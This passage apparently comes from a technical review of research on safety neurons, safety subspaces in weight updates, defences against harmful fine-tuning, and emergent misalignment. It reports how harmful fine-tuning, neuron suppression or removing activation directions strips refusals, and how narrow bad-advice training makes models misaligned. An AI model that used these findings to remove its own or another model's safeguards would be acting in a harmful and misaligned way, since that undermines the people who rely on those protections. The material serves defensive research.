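The researchers tested the edit on seven small models, with 313 harmful requests in each of eight languages. Llama-3.2-1B's unsafe answers fell from 104 to 38 in Indonesian and from 149 to 81 in Japanese, but only from 179 to 144 in Bengali, and they rose from 109 to 115 in Hebrew. The 3B Llama model also became slightly less safe in Hebrew, while all five Qwen models improved. Choosing the neurons a different way lowered Llama-3.2-1B's unsafe answers from 28.3% to 14.9%, slightly better than the 17.5% reached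 with the original choice, so the edit doesn't seem to depend on one particular set of neurons.

### Neurons for text and images

In inputs to vision-language models, the same kind of harm can appear mainly in the image or mainly in the text. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, compared these two cases in ten languages. They scored each hidden unit of the MLP blocks by its average activity times the size of its outgoing weights, then kept the units that were in the top 3% for harmful inputs but not in the top 3% for harmless ones.

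In Qwen3-VL-8B, safety neurons differed more between languages than between images and text. French, Spanish and German shared around 55% to 60% of their safety neurons, while Chinese shared 30% to 40% with Indo-European languages. Within one language, 70% to 80% were shared between image and text risks. Some of this overlap could come from the method, because the researchers used an instruction to refuse when probing for safety neurons, and neurons that respond to that instruction could appear in every set.

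Training the neurons found for text risks also reduced attack success on image risks by 45% on average, and training those found for image risks reduced it on text risks by 60%. For French and Spanish requests, neurons found in German worked better than those found in Chinese, in line with the overlap between languages. But neurons found in another language sometimes worked better than a language's own, and random neurons worked almost as well as safety neurons. Average attack success on image risks fell from 30.7% to 6.2% with safety neurons and to 7.7% with random ones.

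Suppression again separates the neurons more clearly. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) selected neurons that respond to both image and text risks in English and at least one other language. Suppressing them raised attack success by 19.7 points on image risks and 31.4 on text risks. Suppressing neurons that respond to both kinds of risk but are not shared between English and another language raised it by only 4.1 and 6.9 points. General ability barely changed in either case. This is close to the test needed for *Safety Kernel*, although the two groups of neurons may differ in size.

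### Why the findings seem to conflict

Zhang et al. and Xie et al. tested the same two language models on MultiJail, so their results are easy to compare. In attention blocks, the neurons shared with English produced 36% of the full effect in Qwen and 16% in Llama. In MLP blocks, the neurons common to all six languages produced 87% and 90%, although they had to meet a stricter condition. Safety may depend more on language-specific neurons in attention blocks and more on shared ones in MLP blocks.

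The other findings fit this pattern. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 77% of the safety neurons that Zhao and colleagues found were in attention blocks, and switching off those in the first ten layers was enough to end most refusals. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement* found the most MLP safety neurons between layers 20 and 30. Early layers process the words and grammar of a particular language, so less overlap there would not be surprising. However, the scoring methods also differ, and Fei Shen co-authored all four 2026 papers that report suppression tests. An independent group could settle the matter by applying one score to both attention and MLP blocks and measuring overlap layer by layer.

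Different cut-offs also make the overlap figures harder to compare, because the overlap expected by chance is 20% for Poppi and colleagues' sets but only about 0.5% for Zhao and colleagues'. Xie and colleagues selected the same number of neurons for each language, which removes the distortion from unequal set sizes. But this also fills the list for a poorly protected language with neurons that hardly matter for safety, which lowers the overlap.

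Damage can also spread to every language when overlap is low. Suppose each language has 800 separate neurons that detect harmful requests, and all languages share 200 that turn detection into refusal. Any two languages then share only 20% of their safety neurons, but damaging the shared 200 stops refusals in every language. Improving the English detectors doesn't improve the Thai ones. Such a model would lose safety in all languages at once but gain it one language at a time, which is roughly what Poppi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues describe.

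*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that, among languages in which a model is already safe, a direction in its activations that controls refusal in one language also controls it in the others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) extended the test to languages such as Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Directions from languages with at least partial safety alignment worked broadly, but those from strongly misaligned languages did not reliably change refusals in any language. The similarity between two languages' directions did not straightforwardly predict whether one language's direction would work in the other.

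## Weight updates for safety, harm and mathematics compared

Fine-tuning moves a model's weights in particular directions, and some defences, such as Safe LoRA, assume that a few of these directions are specific to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* by comparing the weight changes from training for safety, training on harmful answers and training on mathematics. Li and colleagues point out that this study asked whether safety has its own subspace at all, while they asked whether different datasets lead to the same safety region.

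The study covers Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen-2.5. Subtracting a base model's weights from those of its aligned version gives the alignment update. Alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions, so the researchers made a second, narrower safety update by fine-tuning base models only on the safe answers in BeaverTails. They further trained the aligned and safety-tuned models on 20,000 mathematics problems, 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails, or a mixture with 20% harmful data.

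### Splitting an update into directions

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the matrix into simple parts, each with one input direction and one output direction. Each part takes how far the input points along its input direction, multiplies that by the part's singular value, and outputs the result along its output direction. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions.

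A matrix of weight changes splits up in the same way. Its energy, the sum of its squared entries, equals the sum of its squared singular values, so the parts with the largest singular values account for most of the change.

For each matrix of the alignment update, Ponkshe and colleagues took the span of the k output directions with the largest singular values as a candidate safety subspace. If these directions are the columns of U, then P = UUᵀ projects any other update Δ onto the subspace. This splits Δ into PΔ, which lies in the subspace, and (I − P)Δ, which lies in its orthogonal complement. The energy-kept ratio, ‖PΔ‖²/‖Δ‖², is the fraction of Δ's energy in the subspace.

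Suppose alignment changes a 2×2 matrix by an update with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). The singular values are 4 and 2, and the output directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), each scaled to length 1. The first direction has 16 of the 20 units of energy. Now suppose mathematics training changes only the top-left weight, by 2. Projecting this update onto the first alignment direction gives rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), leaving a remainder with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Each part has half the energy, so the ratio is 0.5, which is also the average for a random direction in two dimensions.

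### Keeping and removing the main alignment directions

In the first experiment, the researchers projected the mathematics and harmful updates onto the candidate subspace, added the result to the aligned model and tested the resulting model. For comparison, they also used randomly selected directions from the alignment update and directions from a random matrix.

The retained energy rose in proportion to k for all three kinds of directions, after both useful and harmful training. Neither update was concentrated in the main alignment directions. Rounding could have contributed to this evenness, because the researchers stored the models in bfloat16 and rounding errors tend to spread over all directions.

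The main directions did have more effect on behavior. The table gives results for k equal to half each matrix's smaller dimension, with random directions chosen from the alignment update. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The harm score is GPT-4o-mini's average rating of answers to AdvBench requests, from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after mathematics training | Main directions only | Random directions only | Harm, before → after harmful training | Main directions only | Random directions only |
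|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify useful and harmful training equally, so they reflect how sensitive the model is in general rather than safety in particular.

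The word "equally" overstates the results. In every model, the main directions beat random ones on mathematics by only 0.01 or 0.02, about the sampling error for a test of 1,319 questions. The differences in harm were clearer. In Llama-2-7B, the main directions preserved 52% of the effect of harmful training, compared with 21% for random directions. For mathematics, the figures were 60% and 50%. Averaged over the five models, the main directions preserved an extra 22% of the effect of harmful training and an extra 14% of the effect of mathematics training, compared with random ones. With half as many directions, the figures were 21% and 10%. The alignment directions may therefore matter somewhat more for safety than for mathematics, but they clearly matter for both.

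The narrower safety update is a weaker test because the safety tuning did not work very well, which left little safety for a subspace to contain or for harmful training to undo. The tuning lowered the harm score from 4.13 to 3.41 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 4.27 to 3.54 in Llama-2-7B, while the developers' own alignment had lowered it to 2.80 and 1.74. Harmful training then raised the safety-tuned models' scores only to 3.79 and 3.84.

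In the second experiment, the researchers tried to clean up the mixed update by removing the main alignment directions from it. The harm score and mathematics accuracy fell together as they removed more directions. Harm should have fallen faster if harmful training had used these directions more than mathematics training did. Removing alignment directions reduced harm about as much as removing random ones, but lowered accuracy more. A defence that filters updates this way would make the model safer mainly by undoing its training.

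The published tables for the mixed update show results for keeping directions rather than removing them, and these results are less clear. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the full update raised accuracy from 0.74 to 0.81 and harm from 1.30 to 1.96. With only the main half of the directions kept, accuracy was 0.75 and harm was 1.60, so a larger share of the increase in harm remained than of the gain in accuracy. The Llama-2-7B figures probably contain a copying error, because the harm scores for the alignment directions and for those of the random matrix are identical at all five settings.

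In the two smaller Qwen models, Ponkshe and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed almost constant whichever directions they kept or removed, so the changes in harm did not come from a general loss of ability. Refusals of harmless requests also stayed low, at about 3% to 6%, so a general tendency to refuse did not explain the changes either. In the smallest Qwen model, they repeated both experiments on ten layers, one at a time, and found none in which safety could be separated from learning.

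### Which updates are most alike?

These experiments can only test directions that stand out in the alignment or safety update. To look for shared directions more generally, the researchers compared the updates in pairs using mode subspace overlap (MSO). This is the subspace measure φ that Wei and colleagues used, with a rule for choosing the number of directions. For each update, it takes the fewest output directions that together hold a chosen share of the energy. If the two updates need k₁ and k₂ directions, which form the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, then

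MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

As with φ, the random baseline in a space of d dimensions is max(k₁, k₂)/d. In the 2×2 example, one direction holds 80% of the alignment update's energy, and one holds all of the mathematics update's energy. Their MSO is 0.5, which equals the baseline.

If safety had its own subspace, the harmful update should overlap most with the alignment update, since it undoes that update's effect. In all five models, every pair of the harmful, alignment and mathematics updates overlapped more than the random baseline, but the largest overlap was between the harmful and mathematics updates. In the safety-tuned models, it was between the mathematics and safety updates, even though the safety and harmful data both came from BeaverTails.

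Part of this pattern could come from how the updates were made. The mathematics and harmful updates start from the same aligned model and use the same training settings, whereas the alignment update starts from the base model and comes from a developer's much longer training. Training the aligned model separately on two unrelated, harmless tasks with those same settings would show how much overlap the shared starting point produces. This explanation works less well for the safety-tuned models, where the mathematics update was more similar to the safety update than to the harmful one.

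Differences in k also affect the comparison. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two updates that need 2,000 and 1,000 directions have an expected overlap of 0.49 by chance, while two that need 1,000 and 400 have an expected overlap of 0.24. An update with its energy spread over more directions therefore tends to look more similar to other updates. Ranking the pairs by (MSO − baseline)/(1 − baseline), which is 0 at chance and 1 for complete overlap, would be fairer than ranking them by MSO.

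MSO also doesn't measure whether two updates move the weights the same way or in opposite ways. Ponkshe and colleagues reverse the sign of the alignment update so that it points back towards the unaligned model, but this doesn't change the subspace it spans or any MSO value. Cosine similarity would show whether harmful training moves the weights opposite to the alignment update while mathematics training moves them at right angles to it.

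The results did not depend on supervised fine-tuning. The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-1B for safety with direct preference optimisation, using 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. They found the same patterns in all three weight experiments, though they tested this on only one small model.

### Overlapping activations can still be separable

The last experiment compared activations instead of weights. Ponkshe and colleagues gave the models 5,000 mathematics problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts, one from BeaverTails and one from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups. They recorded each layer's vector for the last token of the answer and computed the MSO between the sets. Harmful and mathematics prompts overlapped more than expected by chance, and sometimes more than the two harmful sets did with each other. The pattern held for earlier tokens and for harmless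 prompts from a dataset about refusals.

Harmful and harmless prompts may still be separable despite the high overlap here. Suppose every harmful prompt produces the activation (10, 1) and every harmless one produces (10, −1). The main directions of the two sets have an MSO of 0.96, but the sign of the second number separates them perfectly. In real models, most activation energy may likewise reflect features common to all text, while a small difference distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. Wei and colleagues' attention-head classifiers show that such differences exist.

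Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions in activations that switch refusal on or off. They call this local control because it applies to a particular model and set of prompts. But they dispute that these directions form a stable, safety-only subspace that a defence could protect without affecting what the model learns.

### What the projection tests could miss

Their results are good evidence against defences that look for safety in the largest directions of an alignment update, but weaker evidence that safety cannot be separated from other abilities at all.

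These tests rank directions by how much alignment changed them, not by how much refusal depends on them. In the invented network with five weights, alignment changed only c, but harmful training could end refusal by changing e. No decomposition of the alignment update would reveal e, because alignment didn't change it. Real updates may contain small but important changes in their low-energy directions. MSO includes these directions when it covers nearly all the energy, but the subspaces then fill most of the space and overlap heavily by chance.

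Projecting onto output directions also ignores which inputs trigger a change. Suppose harmful requests give a matrix the input (1, 0) and mathematics problems give it (0, 1). An update whose rows are both (1, 0) affects only harmful requests, while one whose rows are both (0, 1) affects only mathematics. Both change the output along the direction (1, 1), so their MSO is 1. A projection on the input side would separate them completely.

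Ponkshe and colleagues also say that they studied only linear subspaces. Refusal can depend on weights in a way that no linear subspace describes. After alignment, the invented network refuses harmful requests as long as a·b is above 1, if its other weights stay fixed. Its weights (a, b) can move from (2, 1) to (4, 0.5) without changing the refusal score, but only along a curve.

### Directions found from prompts

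With ActSVD, Wei and colleagues did find directions whose removal ended most refusals without lowering average accuracy. This does not contradict Ponkshe and colleagues' findings, because ActSVD decomposes a finished model's outputs on harmful and harmless prompts, while Ponkshe and colleagues decomposed changes to the weights. They also did not subtract the directions of a useful update from those of a harmful or safety update, which would have been the closest equivalent to ActSVD.

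*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) provides further evidence that activations help. Its method weights the decomposition of each matrix by the activations it receives and treats the lowest-ranked parts as irrelevant to safety. Discarding up to 1,024 of these parts kept attack success between 1.8% and 5.2%, while ordinary SVD led to a sharp rise. The method also restricts training to changes that preserve the outputs for its harmful prompts, a form of input-side separation. Attack success stayed near its minimum through eight passes over the training data. However, the parts the method keeps are not necessarily specific to safety.

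Mathematical arguments for a safety subspace tend to assume part of what Ponkshe and colleagues question. The proof in *LSSF* (2026) divides a safety update into a part that produces safe behavior and a part that suppresses general ability. It then assumes that the second part cannot be a main component of the model's outputs on safety data, because it does not affect safety. But a main component is one that produces large outputs, whether or not they affect safety.

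*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The paper proves that, under its model of how activations arise, a safety subspace can be recovered almost exactly from these features but not from the original activations. If that model is right, failing to find a subspace in the original activations is weak evidence that none exists. But the model defines the safety subspace as the directions of certain safety features, so the proof cannot show that language models have one.

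Gradients are a more direct way to find directions that affect refusal. The gradient of the loss shows how each weight should change to make a particular answer more likely. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) computed gradients for harmful questions paired with refusals. In four models, the 20 largest singular values held 86% to 95% of the gradients' energy. The directions from one general refusal overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 with those from a set of 256 refusals covering 11 kinds of harm.

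These results suggest that refusals on different subjects push the weights in similar directions, but both figures need a baseline. The rank of one example's gradient for a weight matrix cannot exceed the number of tokens in the example, so a short answer always gives a fairly low-rank gradient. Two sets of 20 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 0.005 by chance, but if one of the sets had 3,000 directions, the overlap would be about 0.73. Short, harmless answers with similar wording would make a good baseline.

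The behavioral evidence is stronger. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 95.2% of harmful requests. Further training on a single refusal reduced this to 0.6% when the refusal was about illegal activity, 16.4% when it was about malware, and zero when it was a general refusal to bypass security checks. In other models, the same kind of repair left performance on mathematics and other tasks almost unchanged. *Safety at One Shot* also reports that a correction using only 20 gradient directions restored safety to its level before harmful training.

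A few directions are therefore enough to restore refusal across many kinds of harm, but they may not be the only ones that affect it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* that gradients for ordinary tasks spread over a broader space than safety gradients and often conflict with them. Their defence removes the conflicting part of each training step. These conflicts are consistent with the shared directions that Ponkshe and colleagues describe, but the sign of a change along a direction can still distinguish a harmful step from a harmless one.

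### Freezing combinations of weights

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, proposed changing the coordinates of the weights before choosing which parameters to freeze. Their method, WSR-Tune, runs the model on harmful prompts paired with refusals and records the inputs to each weight matrix W. The main directions of those inputs form the columns of a matrix U, and the method rewrites the weights as W̃ = WU. Each entry of W̃ describes how strongly one output responds to one of these directions. WSR-Tune scores the entries by the size of their gradients on refusals, freezes the top 10% and trains the rest.

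Each frozen entry is a combination of weights. For example, suppose an output has two weights, and one of the new directions is (1, 1), scaled to length 1. Freezing the entry for that direction keeps the sum of the two weights constant, but training can still raise one by 0.2 and lower the other by 0.2. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing 10% of the entries constrained combinations involving 99.9% of the original weights, but nearly all of those weights could still change, so a list of frozen weights could not describe this safety region.

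Kim and colleagues trained models on mathematics and measured average attack success over direct harmful requests and three jailbreak methods:

| Model | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, WSR-Tune | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.8% | 6.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.0% | 1.4% | 45.9% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.7% | 6.4% | 21.5% | 22.4% |
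| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.3% | 5.6% | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6% | 2.7% | 67.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.4% | 5.0% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

Some competing methods reduced attack success more than WSR-Tune did, but often lost a lot of accuracy. WSR-Tune also kept its advantage when a judge model replaced the keyword test for refusals.

Freezing important weights accounted for much of the improvement in Llama-2-7B-Chat. When Kim and colleagues selected and froze these weights in the original coordinates, attack success fell from 20.8% to 9.2%. Changing the coordinates as well lowered it to 6.9% but reduced accuracy by 1.4 points.

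Another of their experiments suggests that this difference could be partly noise. They reordered the outputs of each matrix and reversed some signs before choosing what to freeze. This only relabels the same entries, so training should be mathematically equivalent, but attack success was 8.4% instead of 6.9%.

The new coordinates had a much larger effect in a separately safety-tuned version of Llama-2-7B. Ordinary training led to 53.8% attack success. Freezing 10% of the original weights reduced this to 34.0%, and freezing 50% reduced it to 18.4%. WSR-Tune reduced it to 14.7% while freezing only 10% of the entries in its new coordinates. This is better evidence that the choice of coordinates matters, because the difference is far larger than the one between the two equivalent runs.

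The method also worked when the researchers used one safety dataset to find the coordinates and another to decide what to freeze. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate was 8.8% when the coordinates came from Circuit Breakers, another collection of harmful prompts and refusals, and the importance scores came from BeaverTails. Swapping the datasets gave 7.5%. Neither result was much worse than using one dataset for both steps. The two datasets seem to identify entries with similar protective effects, although we can't tell from these results how many entries they share.

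These results only partly answer Ponkshe and colleagues. Kim and colleagues measured how much of the activation energy from refusals and from mathematics examples fell along the protected directions. In the original coordinates, the shares were 32% for refusals and 29% for mathematics, a ratio of 1.12. In the new coordinates, they were 53% and 36%, a ratio of 1.48. Protection became more selective, but more than a third of the energy from mathematics examples still fell along the protected directions. Kim and colleagues do not claim complete separation.

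It is also unclear how much the new coordinates depend on safety data. The main input directions for refusals may be much the same as for any other text, so coordinates found from harmless conversations could work nearly as well. Kim and colleagues trained on harmless tasks such as mathematics, medical questions and news classification, so their results do not address the mixed training in which Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together.

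## Fine-tunes on bad advice in different domains

Ponkshe and colleagues made models less safe by training them on unsafe answers to harmful requests. Training on much narrower kinds of bad content, such as code with security holes or poor medical advice, can also make models less safe. If safe behavior depends on one set of weights, we might expect narrow training in different domains to damage that same set.

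Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this kind of damage in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, models praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that 20% of answers in the original experiments were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a broader set of 48. Many later experiments use three other datasets, which contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports.

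The original result does not hold for every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment with secure code as a control. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of 12 open models did with both random seeds, both with over 200 billion parameters. Bad advice can affect much smaller models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the three advice datasets and got misaligned answers to unrelated questions 27% to 35% of the time. The training data and test questions differed, so the two results don't directly conflict.

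### A common direction in the activations

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that domains share something. It defines each model's misalignment direction as an average difference in activations. According to Nadaf, the directions from different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing that same direction from two models fine-tuned on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%. All the models started from the same Qwen2.5 model.

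Other methods give similar results for advice data. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identified internal features in a model fine-tuned on bad health advice. Constraining those features during training also suppressed emergent misalignment in another copy trained on financial advice. Nadaf compared how the medical, financial and sports fine-tunes shifted activations in a 14B model. The shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random updates of matching size.

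Haseeb and Tahir looked for the attention heads involved. They copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards the misalignment direction. They ranked 368 heads this way for each dataset, and three heads were in the top five for all three. Three random sets of five would almost never have even one head in common. They then gave the top five heads in each fine-tuned model the outputs those heads would have had in the original model:

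| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads restored | With random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Copying their outputs from one fine-tuned model into another reproduced, on average, 59% to 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The final tests used only nine questions, and the sample answers all came from the medical model. More importantly for the question of shared weights, a head's output depends on everything the model computes before it, so fine-tuning could have changed the outputs of the same three heads by changing quite different weights in earlier layers.

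### Common directions without common weights

Two fine-tunes can move activations in the same direction while changing different weights. Suppose a matrix turns four inputs into two outputs, and the input is (1, 1, 1, 1) for every question. Medical training adds 2 and 1 to the two weights from the first input, and financial training adds 2 and 1 to the two weights from the third. Both fine-tunes move the output by (2, 1), so their activation directions have a cosine of 1, and removing that direction from the output cancels either kind of damage. But the cosine between the two weight updates is 0, because they have no changed weights in common.

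Weight updates can also share a direction even when their most-changed weights differ. Suppose medical training changes the first of nine weights by 4 and the other eight by 1, while financial training changes the second by 4 and the others by 1. The cosine between these updates is 15/24, or about 0.63, but an IoU based on the top weight is 0. If misalignment depends on the sum of the nine changes, the top weight contributes only a third of it. A method that selects the few largest changes would find two separate regions and miss most of the damage the updates have in common.

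*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (Arturi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared weight updates between domains. According to Nadaf, it found that different narrow tasks update overlapping low-rank subspaces. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that it covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they found no consistent emergent misalignment at that size.

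Overlapping subspaces are weaker evidence for shared weights than they may seem. In the example with four inputs, the two updates share no weights, yet a measure of output directions such as MSO would show complete overlap. The straight line between two fine-tuned models, the "linearity" in the title, has the same limitation. A model halfway between the medical and financial versions would have half of each update, so its output would still move by (2, 1) and it would be as misaligned as either of them.

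Real models show a similar gap between activations and weights. Soligo and colleagues also trained a very small update that writes along a single direction. Nadaf reports that the cosine similarity between that direction and the misalignment direction in the activations was only 0.04. Removing the misalignment direction from the update lowered misaligned answers only from 17% to 13%. Later layers must therefore turn much of what the update writes into misaligned behavior.

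### Blocking the shared part

Nadaf's interventions come closer to testing whether protecting a shared region would keep a model safe. Nadaf first ran the original model, before any harmful training, on the same responses after each of two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The main differences in the model's activations gave a four-dimensional "persona" subspace for each of four domains, including code. These subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random ones.

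Removing this persona subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the narrow bad answers it was being trained on, so the intervention may have prevented it from adopting any bad persona. Adding the subspace to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned without any fine-tuning.

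Blocking the same subspace in the weight updates barely changed the share of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it. Nadaf then built another subspace directly from the weight updates of the medical, financial and sports models and prevented a new fine-tune from changing the weights within it. This reduced misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities of sample answers, fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 when the blocked subspace was random. The shared weight subspace seems to contribute somewhat to the misalignment, but training can produce most of it through other changes.

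Individual weights in the original model may matter more. Orgad and colleagues also applied their pruning method to emergent misalignment. They had a fine-tuned model answer questions from a narrow dataset, used those answers to find weights in the original model that supported bad advice, and set those weights to zero before fine-tuning the original model. The pruned model could still learn the narrow behavior but gave fewer misaligned answers outside that domain. In most cases, removing weights found using one domain also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another.

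This is the most direct evidence that individual weights are shared between domains. It concerns the weights that emergent misalignment relies on, which need not be the ones that fine-tuning changes. In the invented five-weight network, changing e ends refusal only if the harmful request activates neuron T through d, so deleting d beforehand would prevent the damage even though training never changed d.

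### Bad behavior or the form of the data?

Fine-tunes on bad advice might resemble each other because they all train bad behavior, because their data have the same form, or because they start from the same model. The medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of requests for advice and answers, so comparing these three fine-tunes cannot show whether a resemblance comes from the bad behavior or from the form of the data.

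Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, varied content and form separately. They rewrote bad medical advice as code. For instance, a question about eligibility to donate blood became a programming task with the same wrong answer. They did the same with a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music, which also causes emergent misalignment although a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos harms nobody. The table gives the average cosine between the resulting misalignment directions:

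| Model | Fine-tunes compared | Same form? | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | Yes | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | No | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | No | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | Yes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | No | 0.46 |
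| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | No | −0.12 |

In the Qwen model, the fine-tune on bad medical advice was more similar to the one on odd tastes in music than to the one on the same medical advice written as code, so form accounts for much of the similarity. Content also matters. The cosine between the medical advice and code fine-tunes was 0.46 when the code had the same content and −0.12 when it did not.

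Removing a direction derived from one domain can increase misalignment in a model fine-tuned on another. In an Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction derived from insecure code increased them to 15.28%. The increase is surprising because the two directions are almost perpendicular, and removing random directions at the same layer would help explain it. Whatever the explanation, the result contradicts the idea that one misalignment direction works for every dataset.

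The form of the training data also affects how much misalignment it causes. Training on the code versions caused on average 52.5% less misalignment than training on the same content written as advice or chat. Li, Dai and colleagues attribute this to code being less similar to the test questions, which are mostly open-ended. The further a question was from the training data in the original model's activations, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found moderate to high overlap between fine-tuning's effects on activations for training questions and for test questions.

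Misalignment can spread to questions similar to the training examples even when those examples contain nothing bad. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four models on acceptable examples of choosing farm animals by sex. The rate of misaligned answers about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%. On the usual questions for emergent misalignment, the same models gave misaligned answers at most 2% of the time. A shared "bad behavior" component is not needed to explain harm that spreads to one closely related topic, but it could still explain why training on bad advice affects so many topics.

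### Controls with good advice

Form is not the whole explanation, because good advice in the same form causes much less misalignment. Nadaf trained one model on bad data from four domains and another on harmless data matched for amount and variety. The first gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, and the second 1.0%.

The internal changes from harmful and harmless training were much more alike than the resulting behavior. Harmful training raised the log-probability of a set of misaligned sample answers by 128 on average, and harmless training raised it by 115, so most of the increase came from fine-tuning in general. Nadaf's similarity of 0.90 between the three advice models likewise needs to be compared with the similarity between three models fine-tuned on good advice, because random updates show only how much similarity to expect by chance.

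The control by Haseeb and Tahir has a similar gap. They restored the medical model's top five heads in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, and this hardly changed the model's preference between aligned and misaligned answers. But that model had little misalignment to remove. Ranking the good-advice model's heads the same way would show whether the three shared heads respond to fine-tuning on bad advice in particular or on any advice.

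Writing style is harder to rule out, but Nadaf tested it in the original model by replacing the reckless and careful speakers with contrasts in style. The style subspaces overlapped between domains even more than the persona ones, at 0.80, probably because formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in medicine and in code. The main persona directions and the main style directions had an overlap of 0.18, so style could account for part of the persona subspace but not most of it.

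Good and bad answers also have to match in length. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternated training on risky and safe answers to the same financial questions. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model and make it resist further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the risky answers could misalign the model again. They also found no consistent relation between misaligned behavior and the cosine similarity of successive weight changes during training.

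### The same starting model

Cosine similarity between weight updates depends heavily on whether they start from the same weights. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) reports an average of 0.42 for updates trained on the same task from the same model with different random seeds. For updates to different models, the average was about 0.001. Different models' weights are in different coordinates, so we should not expect their updates to share a common set of weights even if the models learn the same behavior.

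Updates from the same starting model are not always similar, though. In *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026), updates for two sets of mathematics word problems had a cosine near zero. If the cosine between updates for medical and financial advice is consistently well above that for such pairs of harmless tasks, the starting model alone cannot explain their similarity. The runs should also use different seeds so that they don't share LoRA's random starting values. Haseeb and Tahir used one seed for all three datasets, so they could not compare agreement between domains with agreement between two runs on the same domain.

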